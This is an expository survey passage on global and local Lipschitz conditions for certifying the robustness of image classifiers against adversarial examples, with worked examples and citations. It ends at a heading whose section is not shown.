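# Local and relaxed Lipschitz conditions for robust image classifiers

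## What does it mean for a classifier to treat similar images alike?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "horse". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic until the network labels a large collection of example images correctly. People expect a classifier to give the same label to two images that they can hardly tell apart, but ordinary networks do not meet this expectation. An attacker can take a photograph that the network labels correctly, change its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and get a different label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example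 of an altered image that still looks like a panda to people but that the network labels as some other animal.

Image classifiers can fail to treat similar images alike, and Lipschitz conditions state exactly what treating them alike would require. The usual condition sets a single limit, across all possible images, on how fast the network's output may change as the image changes. Weaker conditions apply the limit only near real images, let it vary with distance, allow exceptions, or require only some labels to be kept apart.

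### The discovery of adversarial examples

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups that worked independently. One came from computer security. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, asked how an attacker could get a malicious file past a detector. They illustrated their method with a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The method started with an image of a 3 and changed it step by step in whatever direction lowered the classifier's score for "3" fastest, up to a fixed total change. The classifier labelled the result a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. In PDF files, adding five to ten keywords almost always got malware past the simplest of their detectors.

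Those changes to the digits were visible, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found invisible ones in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled correctly, and altered each one until the network classified it as an ostrich. The typical change per pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They found changes that caused misclassification for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

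Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small network's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0% with adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them still got the right label. A classifier can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to each test image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that deep networks share this weakness with linear classifiers, which only add up weighted pixel values.

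### Images as points, and the distance between them

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, contains colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. Every possible image of this size is then a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, and most of these images look like television static.

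"Similar" now needs a metric: a rule that gives every two points a distance, which is zero only if they coincide, is the same in both directions, and never shrinks by way of a detour. Work on robustness mostly uses the ℓp family of distances, for which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general formula. Two members matter most. If z is the list of differences between two images, value by value, then

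- the ℓ2 distance is √(z₁² + z₂² + … ), the ordinary straight-line distance;
- the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference, max |zᵢ|.

Suppose that every one of the 3,072 values shifts by 8/255, or eight brightness steps. The ℓ∞ distance is 8/255 ≈ 0.031. The ℓ2 distance is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. Compare this with two other changes to the same image:

| Change | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance |
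|---|---|---|
| Every value shifts by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 |
| Every value shifts by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.50 |

A faint change to the whole image and a single white dot are almost equally large in ℓ2, but their sizes in ℓ∞ differ by a factor of 32. The choice of norm matters because robustness tests fix a perturbation radius, ε, which is the largest distance by which an attacker may change an input. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and at 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The first change in the table just fits within the ℓ∞ limit but is more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

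### Scores and margins

A classifier uses a score function to give each class a number, then outputs the class with the highest score. If "cat" scores 6.0, "dog" 4.5 and everything else less, the label is "cat". The margin is the highest score minus the second highest, here 1.5. Because the score function is continuous, the label can change only where the margin has shrunk to zero.

A large margin does not guarantee that an image is far from the point where its label flips. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin was 10.2 at the image itself and fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, alters each by about a third of one brightness step.

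### Robustness and its two estimates

Given a distance metric and a radius ε, a classifier is robust at a point x if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε of x. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs at which the classifier is both correct and robust. When ε = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on every image within the allowed distance. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of a single CIFAR-10 image there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Some methods are more efficient than checking them all, but Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. In practice, no known method handles all large cases, so researchers estimate robust accuracy using upper and lower bounds.

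An attack is a search for an adversarial example within the radius. Finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but if the attack finds none, a better search might still succeed. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and this bound can be far too high. In all but one case, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was larger than 10% in 13 of 49 cases and larger than 30% in 8.

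A certificate is a proof that the label cannot change within some distance of the input, called the certified radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) measures its networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a classifier may be robust at an input where nobody can prove it.

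The gap between the certified lower bound on robust accuracy and the upper bound found by attack can be narrow or wide. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a network that classified 36.69% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and was certifiably robust on 35.84%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. A second network, which they used to help train the first, reached 41.99% under attack. They put its certified accuracy at roughly zero because their verification program could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so its true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between zero and 42%.

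The two estimates are still far apart across the field. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy under attack at this radius, which Brau and colleagues still list as the best result in 2026. The highest certified accuracy in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.39%. Certified accuracies in ℓ2 look better, but the radii are small. The best network of Hu and colleagues has 81.7% certified robust accuracy at 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Percentages for different distances or radii are not directly comparable.

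### The Lipschitz inequality

Certificates need some limit on how quickly the scores can change, and the most common one is more than a century old. A function g satisfies a Lipschitz condition if there is a number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′| for all x and x′.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds. For a function of one variable with a slope everywhere, it is the steepest slope. The sigmoid, g(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and appears in many neural networks. It is steepest at x = 0, and Luo and colleagues show that its constant is 1/4, correcting an earlier publication that gave it as 1. Moving x by 2 can therefore change the output by at most 0.5. Between −1 and 1 the actual change is 0.46. Between 4 and 6 it is less than 0.02, but the bound is still 0.5 because the same constant must hold where the curve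 is steepest. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line because its slope grows without limit.

For a classifier, the Lipschitz condition applies to the score function. The distance between two images' lists of scores must be at most L times the distance between the images. The condition cannot apply to the labels, because an arbitrarily small change to an image can switch its label from "cat" to "dog", and no finite L allows such a jump.

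Szegedy and colleagues already suspected a connection with adversarial examples. If one layer of a network can stretch a change by at most a factor of 10 and the next by at most 7, the two together stretch it by at most 70. They computed such bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet and got values between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to about 790,000 before counting the layers that rescale the signal. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. How small the bound must be depends on the margin, and dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives, up to a fixed factor, a certified radius.

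### Three claims in one phrase

"Similar inputs get similar labels" can be a claim about the true labels, the classifier's labels or the classifier's scores, and each of these claims can hold while another fails.

The claim that similar images share a true label is about images and the people who label them, and doesn't depend on any classifier. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it normally holds for imperceptible changes, and Croce and colleagues use radii intended to keep it true. It does not quite hold at a radius of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated from this small study that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, so about one altered image in ten no longer fits its original label. A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image is counted as robust but is arguably wrong.

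The claim also cannot hold for all pairs of images at any useful radius. If we blend a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a ship in 32 equal steps, no step changes any pixel value by more than 8/255. Somewhere along the way, the true label has to change or the picture has to stop showing anything recognizable.

If treating similar images alike means giving them the same label, it amounts to robustness at a point. The blending argument applies here as well, since a classifier that was robust at every possible image with this radius would have to give all images the same label. It therefore makes sense to require robustness only at some inputs, in practice those that resemble real data. Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere, but if cats are one of ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 10%. Brau and colleagues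 make the same point about certificates. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate guarantees only that it gives nearby images the same wrong label.

A Lipschitz condition limits how quickly a classifier's scores change as the image changes. Robustness requires only that the label stay the same, and neither property implies the other. Scores can change steeply without changing the label, for instance if the winning score rises while the others stay fixed. The label can also flip when scores change very slowly, if the margin between the top two scores is tiny. Dividing all scores by 1,000 makes the Lipschitz constant 1,000 times smaller but changes no labels. A Lipschitz constant is therefore informative about robustness only when compared with the margin.

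### Which distance, and which pairs

Stating this intuition mathematically requires two choices, one of which is how to measure distance. Biggio and colleagues held that the distance depends on the application. For spam, it might count the words an attacker can change before the message loses its meaning. For images, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are convenient, but neither was designed to match human perception, so some researchers use perceptual distances instead.

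The other choice is which pairs of inputs the condition should cover. It could cover all pairs of possible images, all pairs within a small region, only the pairs that include a given photograph, or only pairs with different labels. A condition on all pairs also constrains the classifier on random noise that no camera will record. If the condition covers too few pairs, an adversarial example can be very close to a photograph without violating the condition.

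## Why is a global Lipschitz bound not enough to describe robustness?

A global Lipschitz bound uses one constant to limit how much the output may change between any two possible images, relative to the distance between them. Such a bound cannot hold for the labels. A global bound on the scores gives a valid guarantee, but the guaranteed radius is often much smaller than the distance at which the label changes.

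### Labels cannot change gradually

To apply the Lipschitz inequality to labels, we need a distance between them. Let it be 0 if two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose a classifier satisfies the inequality with some constant L. Then any two images less than 1/L apart must have the same label, because their labels are less than 1 apart. If we blend a photograph of a cat into one of a ship in steps shorter than 1/L, no step can change the label, so the classifier must label the ship "cat" too. The same argument works for any two images and any L, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy the inequality.

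The proof needs a connected input space, meaning an unbroken line of possible images between the two photographs. If the only permitted inputs were cats and ships, and every cat were at least 0.5 away from every ship, the labels would satisfy the inequality with L = 2, because the label would change only across the gap. Image files have tiny gaps like this. Two different files differ by at least one brightness step, or 1/255 in ℓ∞, so every classifier of image files is Lipschitz with L = 255. But that bound only guarantees an unchanged label at distances below 1/255, where there is no other file.

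We can avoid this problem by applying the Lipschitz condition to a quantity that can vary gradually, such as the scores, the outcome probabilities, or an average of the labels over random noise.

### Similar people, similar odds

Probabilities were the choice of Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who were concerned with people and not with images. One of their examples is a bank that decides which credit card to advertise to each visitor to a website. Their classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, then draws the outcome at random. Fairness requires that

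D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

Here d is a number that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand, and D is a distance between distributions. D can be the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and the first has a 70% chance of approval, the second's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

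A classifier that gives everyone the same odds always satisfies the condition, so satisfying it does not make a classifier useful. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition, and show that a linear program can find that classifier efficiently.

This solution does not transfer directly to images. Two identical applicants with a 50% chance of approval can still get opposite decisions, and few people would accept an image classifier that chooses its label at random. If the bank instead approved everyone whose chance exceeds 50%, decisions would again jump at that threshold. The condition also covers fewer pairs than a global bound, since Dwork and colleagues apply it to real individuals and not to every possible record. They regard the choice of d as one of the hardest parts of their proposal, and expect that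 a regulator or a civil rights organization would often supply it.

### From scores to a certified radius

An image classifier already computes something gradual, namely its scores. Suppose that the score function has the Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, so that changing an image by a distance t moves its list of scores by at most L·t. Let A be the winning class and B any other class, and let a and b be the changes in their scores. The lead of A over B then changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²),

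|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · t.

The worst case is that A's score falls and B's rises by the same amount. B cannot overtake A until the change has used up A's lead, and A's smallest lead over any class is the margin. The label is therefore safe at every distance below

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, credit this certificate to a 2018 paper by Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama. Here it is for a classifier whose two highest scores are 3.0 and 1.6, and for the same classifier with all scores multiplied by ten:

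| Two highest scores | Margin | L | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 1.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3.0 and 1.6 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 30 and 16 | 14 | 10 | 0.99 |

The last row is the first classifier with its outputs multiplied by ten. Its Lipschitz constant and margin are both ten times larger, so the radius stays the same.

For ℓ∞, the factor √2 becomes 2 because the two scores can each move by the full L·t in opposite directions. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) gives both versions. With L = 1, now measured in ℓ∞, the scores 3.0 and 1.6 give a radius of 0.7.

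The formula is somewhat conservative, since it allows for the worst combination of two score changes even if that combination never occurs. If brightening an image raises all its scores equally, L includes the change even though it doesn't affect the label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) avoids this by bounding the difference between the two scores directly. If that difference is g at the image and has Lipschitz constant K, it can change by at most K per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero within a distance of g/K.

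The ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 must have a Lipschitz constant above 100, because a smaller constant would certify too large a radius. Brau and colleagues also tested a network with L = 1 on the same CIFAR-10 image and obtained a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Ordinary training tends to inflate the scores because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, even if no predicted label changes. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that if this loss approaches zero on a training set with at least two labels, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In one of the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the norm of the network's weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the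 data while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%. A constant that rises during training may therefore partly reflect a change in the scale of the scores.

### Why the constant is hard to know

The certificate requires an upper bound on L, because an underestimate would make it invalid. A loose upper bound makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard for common networks, as Béthune and colleagues and Delattre and colleagues note. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers takes less computation, and Szegedy and colleagues did this for AlexNet. Luo and colleagues prove that this product is always an upper bound on L.

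The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a loose bound on the network's constant because the layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return the original numbers, so their true constant is 1.

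In deep networks the error compounds. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, trained nine networks on a dataset of Californian housing and compared three numbers for each. One was the layer product. Another was the output of ECLipsE, a program that estimates the constant more sharply from the weights. For the third they ran the network on the data and took the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two data points, a by-product of their work on the discrete modulus of continuity. Four of the nine networks give the picture:

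| Layers × neurons per layer | Layer product | ECLipsE | Largest ratio in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3 × 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5 × 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20 × 200 | 10¹⁸ | 0.058 | 0.00000007 |

The last row is an extreme case, because the 20-layer networks had learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same output for every input. The three-layer networks fitted the data well, but the product is still 26 to 180 times the largest observed ratio. These networks predict a number rather than a class, but the multiplication works the same way in a classifier.

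Neither of the smaller numbers can safely replace the product in a certificate. The largest ratio in the data is a lower bound on L, because a pair of inputs outside the dataset may have a larger ratio. In the first three rows, the ECLipsE value is below even this ratio. An upper bound on L cannot be smaller than a ratio that occurs, so Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimated the constant for these networks. For the smallest network, the table shows only that L is between 5.22 and 134.

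Underestimated Lipschitz constants have already produced false certificates. Some programs compute a layer's Lipschitz constant by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a value. Brau and colleagues describe an audit by Tobler, Syeda and Murray of a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, although most of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

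For some networks no finite bound exists. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, use a layer called attention. It treats the input as a sequence of items and replaces each item with a weighted average of all of them, with weights that themselves depend on products of the items. Take the simplest case, two items that are single numbers, u and v, with all adjustable weights set to 1. The new value of u is

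(u·e^(u·u) + v·e^(u·v)) / (e^(u·u) + e^(u·v)).

At u = 0, the slope of this expression with respect to u is 1/2 + v²/4. That is 25.5 for v = 10 and about 2,500 for v = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every v. Pixel values are limited, so a smooth network restricted to them has a finite constant, but a good bound on that constant is hard to find. Several groups have designed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

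### Building the bound into the layers

Engineers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, instead of measuring L after training. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then apply a simple function to each number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so its constant is 1. The constant of the matrix in ℓ2 is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, the product of the layers' constants is also at most 1, however many layers there are. The certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, and the network already computes the margin when it classifies an image.

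Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the limit. An early method adds a penalty to the training loss when a matrix departs from orthogonality, the property of preserving all lengths. The penalty only encourages orthogonality, so it does not strictly guarantee the resulting Lipschitz constant. Other methods train a free matrix θ and compute the weights from it with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix, such as the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this formula gives a rotation, which preserves lengths, for any θ. Another option is to change the optimizer instead of the network, so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

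A 1-Lipschitz network still has tiny certified radii if its margins are tiny, so its training loss has to reward large margins as well as correct labels. A common loss penalizes every example whose margin is below √2·ε, the margin needed for a certificate at the target radius ε.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing obtains a known Lipschitz constant without access to the network's internals. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixel values of each copy, labels the copies with the original classifier, and outputs the most frequent label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the label A. A small change to the image hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so p changes gradually even if the original classifier jumps from one label to another.

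The guarantee comes from measuring p on a different scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Brau and colleagues restate a theorem of Salman and colleagues, by which Φ⁻¹(p) is Lipschitz in ℓ2 with the constant 1/σ for any original classifier whatever. With two classes, the label flips when p falls to 0.5, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. A quantity that starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance cannot get there before

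certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. For more than two classes, Delattre and colleagues give the radius as (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels. Most implementations replace p₂ with 1 − p₁, its highest possible value, which gives the two-class formula. The resulting radius is still valid but can be much smaller than the one from the full formula. If p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2, the full formula gives 0.55σ and the two-class formula gives only 0.25σ.

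The bound is global and applies to any network, including transformers, but it holds for the smoothed classifier, not the original. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, enough noise to ruin the accuracy of a network that has not trained on noisy images. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, each of which the network must classify. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many copies. There is also a small probability that the sample is unrepresentative and the certificate is wrong.

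### Does the constraint limit what a network can express?

One criticism of global Lipschitz bounds is that a network whose output can change only slowly with its input might be unable to learn complicated distinctions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) records this criticism. The best-known statement of it is in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018), which proves a narrower claim.

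The first result from Huster and colleagues favours Lipschitz bounds. For any training set with two labels in which examples with different labels are more than c apart, they construct a function by placing a cone of height 1 over each positive example, falling to zero at a distance of c/2, and an inverted cone under each negative one. Cones with opposite signs do not overlap, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of 2/c and the correct sign everywhere within c/2 of every training example. They add that it would probably do badly on new images, since it is zero away from the training examples.

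Huster and colleagues object to the layer product, which bounds a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant by multiplying the constants of its layers. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), but in ℓ∞ the second layer, which adds two numbers, has constant 2, so the layer product is also 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement gives a smaller product. They add up all the changes in a function's slope along a line, plus the size of the slope at both far ends. For |x|, the slope goes from −1 to 1, so the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the layer product is k, this total cannot exceed 2k, so |x| needs k ≥ 2. Every further bend adds to the total, and no finite k is large enough for a wave that continues forever. Penalizing the layer product during training therefore discourages bends that would not harm robustness.

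They extend the theorem to ℓ2 by claiming that the ℓ2 norm of a matrix never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm, which is false. For example, the matrix that maps a number t to the pair (t, t) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √2. However, Brau and colleagues cite separate evidence for a similar limit, a proof by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that ReLU networks with norm-constrained layers cannot represent |x| without reducing its slope somewhere.

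Huster and colleagues trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits with a penalty on the product. The penalty enlarged the certified region up to a point, beyond which strengthening it only reduced accuracy. Adding layers helped little. The certificates were about equally poor on training and test images, which suggests that the problem was inflexible networks rather than overfitting.

The GroupSort activation function, proposed by Anil and colleagues, removes this obstacle. It sorts numbers within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. To compute |x|, a network can form the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sort it in descending order to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), then subtract the second number from the first and divide by √2. Each of these three steps has an ℓ2 constant of 1. ReLU also works if the layer adds its input back in, since x − 2·max(x, 0) = −|x|. Brau and colleagues report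 proofs that both kinds of network can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the GroupSort proof is for ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten classes.

Béthune and colleagues' first argument against the broader criticism is the rescaling in the table above. Any network with a finite constant L becomes 1-Lipschitz if we divide its scores by L, and its labels stay the same. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore represent any decision boundary that an ordinary network can. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the certificates are large, because the division shrinks the margins by the same factor.

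Their Proposition 1 goes further. If a two-class classifier is defined on a set of inputs where each label's region is closed, meaning that it includes its own edge, then some 1-Lipschitz function is positive on one region and negative on the other. The proof uses the signed distance to the boundary, which is each input's distance from the boundary with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. With a single score of this kind, the certified radius is the size of the score. Here it equals the true distance to the boundary, which is the largest radius any certificate could give. However, two closed regions without a common point cannot cover a connected space, for much the same reason that labels cannot be Lipschitz. In such a space, the proposition therefore holds for "any boundary" only if the classifier leaves some inputs between the classes unlabelled.

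The experiments of Béthune and colleagues agree with the theory. One 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, with 99.96% accuracy on the training images. This shows that such networks can fit complicated boundaries. The accuracy is not evidence of robustness, because a network that memorizes random labels has to give similar images different labels. Béthune and colleagues also acknowledge that the constraint limits regression, where the network has to output a particular number and rescaling would make the answer wrong.

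Béthune and colleagues blame the poor accuracy of earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on the training loss. If two examples with different labels are 1 apart, a 1-Lipschitz score can give them at most +0.5 and −0.5. Cross-entropy is then still 0.47 for each example, even though both are correctly classified, and training can lower the average loss by misclassifying a few difficult examples to move the scores of many easy ones further from zero. Multiplying the scores by 100 inside the loss makes the loss for the same two examples practically zero, so training can focus on the difficult ones. They call this factor the temperature. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature favours accuracy over large certificates. At the low extreme, the network maximizes its average certificate, counting certificates on wrong answers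 as negative, and they prove that such a classifier can be almost as bad as guessing even when the classes do not overlap.

Huster and colleagues identify a defect in one way of computing the bound, and Béthune and colleagues show that the bound does not restrict the labels. But a global constant is still not a good measure of how robust an already trained network is. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with one example at −1 and another at 1, and a classifier decides by the sign of its score. If the score is x, then L is 1 and the certified radius at x = 1 is 1, which is correct. Now suppose the score is −1 up to x = −0.1, rises linearly to +1 at x = 0.1, and stays there. All the labels are the same as before, so the classifier is just as robust. But the steep part has a slope of 10, so L is 10 and the certified radius falls to 0.1. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because it changes L and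 the score at x = 1 by the same factor and leaves the radius at 0.1.

The steep part is 0.9 away from the example, and the score does not change between the two, so a bound that holds only within 0.9 of the example would certify a radius of 0.9. For the same reason, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* replaces the global constant with the constant near the given image, which is never larger than the global one and often much smaller.

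## What do local Lipschitz conditions require, and which is the weakest that still protects a label?

A local Lipschitz condition limits how fast the scores may change only near one image. It comes in two versions, and the weaker one is enough to certify the label. Even weaker conditions can also protect a label. The weakest requires only that no other class's score reach the predicted class's score within the perturbation radius, which is equivalent to robustness at that image.

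### All pairs or a fixed centre

Let f be the score function, x an image and R a radius. The all-pairs local Lipschitz condition requires

|f(y) − f(z)| ≤ L · |y − z| for all y and z within R of x.

The fixed-centre local Lipschitz condition requires the inequality only between x and its neighbours:

|f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L · |y − x| for all y within R of x.

The guarantee in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* assumes the all-pairs version, but a certificate doesn't need it. The derivation of the formula margin / (√2 · L) compares the scores at the image with the scores at one altered copy. It never compares two altered copies with each other. A fixed-centre constant is therefore enough, provided that we claim nothing beyond R:

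certified radius = the smaller of margin / (√2 · L) and R.

In the earlier example, the score climbs a ramp from −1 to +1 between x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, and an input at x = 1 is a true distance of 1 from the boundary. (The √2 drops out because there is only one score.) The global constant of 10 certified a radius of 0.1. The all-pairs condition certifies 0.9, because any larger ball includes part of the ramp, where L is 10. The fixed-centre condition allows R = 1. The score falls by 1 at a distance of 1, and by less than the distance at every shorter distance, so L and the certified radius are both 1.

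The fixed-centre condition can hold with a small L even when no L satisfies the all-pairs condition. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a function that equals x if x is rational and 0 if it is not. Its value at x differs from its value at 0 by at most |x|, so the fixed-centre condition holds at 0 with L = 1 for any radius. But everywhere else the function jumps between neighbouring rational and irrational numbers, so no L satisfies the all-pairs condition. A score function has to be continuous, which this one is not. However, x · sin(1/x), with the value 0 at 0, is continuous and has the same property. It stays within |x| of zero, while its oscillations get steeper without limit close to 0.

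A fixed-centre constant is practical to find for ReLU networks because neurons that output zero at x, and are far from switching on, still output zero at nearby images. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, leave these neurons out of the weight matrices before multiplying the layers' norms. In a network for handwritten digits, at most half the neurons in each layer were active at any test image, and the resulting constants were typically a third to a half of the global one.

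### Bounding slopes near the image

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved what they describe as the first robustness guarantees for individual inputs. They bound leads, not separate scores. Let g be the winning class's lead over a rival at x, and let K(R) be the steepest slope of that lead anywhere within R of x. The slope is the norm of the gradient, which lists the lead's rate of change with respect to each pixel value. For ℓ2 distances, this norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞ distances, it is the sum of the absolute rates, because an attacker can change every pixel by the full amount at once. With two classes, the theorem gives

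certified radius = the largest value, over all R, of min( g / K(R), R ).

With more classes, g / K(R) is the smallest such ratio over all rivals.

The proof by Hein and Andriushchenko follows the straight line from x to the altered image. Each short step changes the lead by at most the slope at that point times the step's length. Over a distance t ≤ R, the lead therefore falls by at most K(R) · t, so it stays positive while t is less than g / K(R). Only slopes inside the ball matter, because the line stays inside it.

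Choosing R involves a trade-off, because a smaller R caps the certified radius and a larger R can raise the slope bound. Suppose the input is a single number and changing it by t turns the lead into 3 − t − t². The lead starts at g = 3, and its steepest slope within R is K(R) = 1 + 2R. At R = 1 the slope bound is 3, so g / K(R) is 1 and the certified radius is 1. Any other R gives a smaller radius. A global bound certifies nothing here, because the slope grows without limit.

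The lead actually reaches zero at t ≈ 1.30. The theorem gives a smaller radius because bounding the slope over a whole ball amounts to an all-pairs condition, which limits how much the lead changes between any two points in the ball. The fixed-centre constant is smaller, since the lead's change from the centre, divided by the distance, is at most 1 + R. The smaller of 3 / (1 + R) and R is largest at R ≈ 1.30, which is the exact radius. For a linear classifier, whose slopes are the same everywhere, the theorem is exact.

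Hein and Andriushchenko compared certificates from global and local bounds on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On handwritten digits, the global certificate was on average 69% as large as the local one for a network without regularization. On CIFAR-10 it was 22% as large, and 13% for a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. But a valid local bound can still be very loose. They also tested kernel methods, which score an image by its similarity to the training images. The average certified radius was between 0.037 and 0.058, while the adversarial examples they found were on average 1.9 to 3.1 away.

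### Counting only harmful changes

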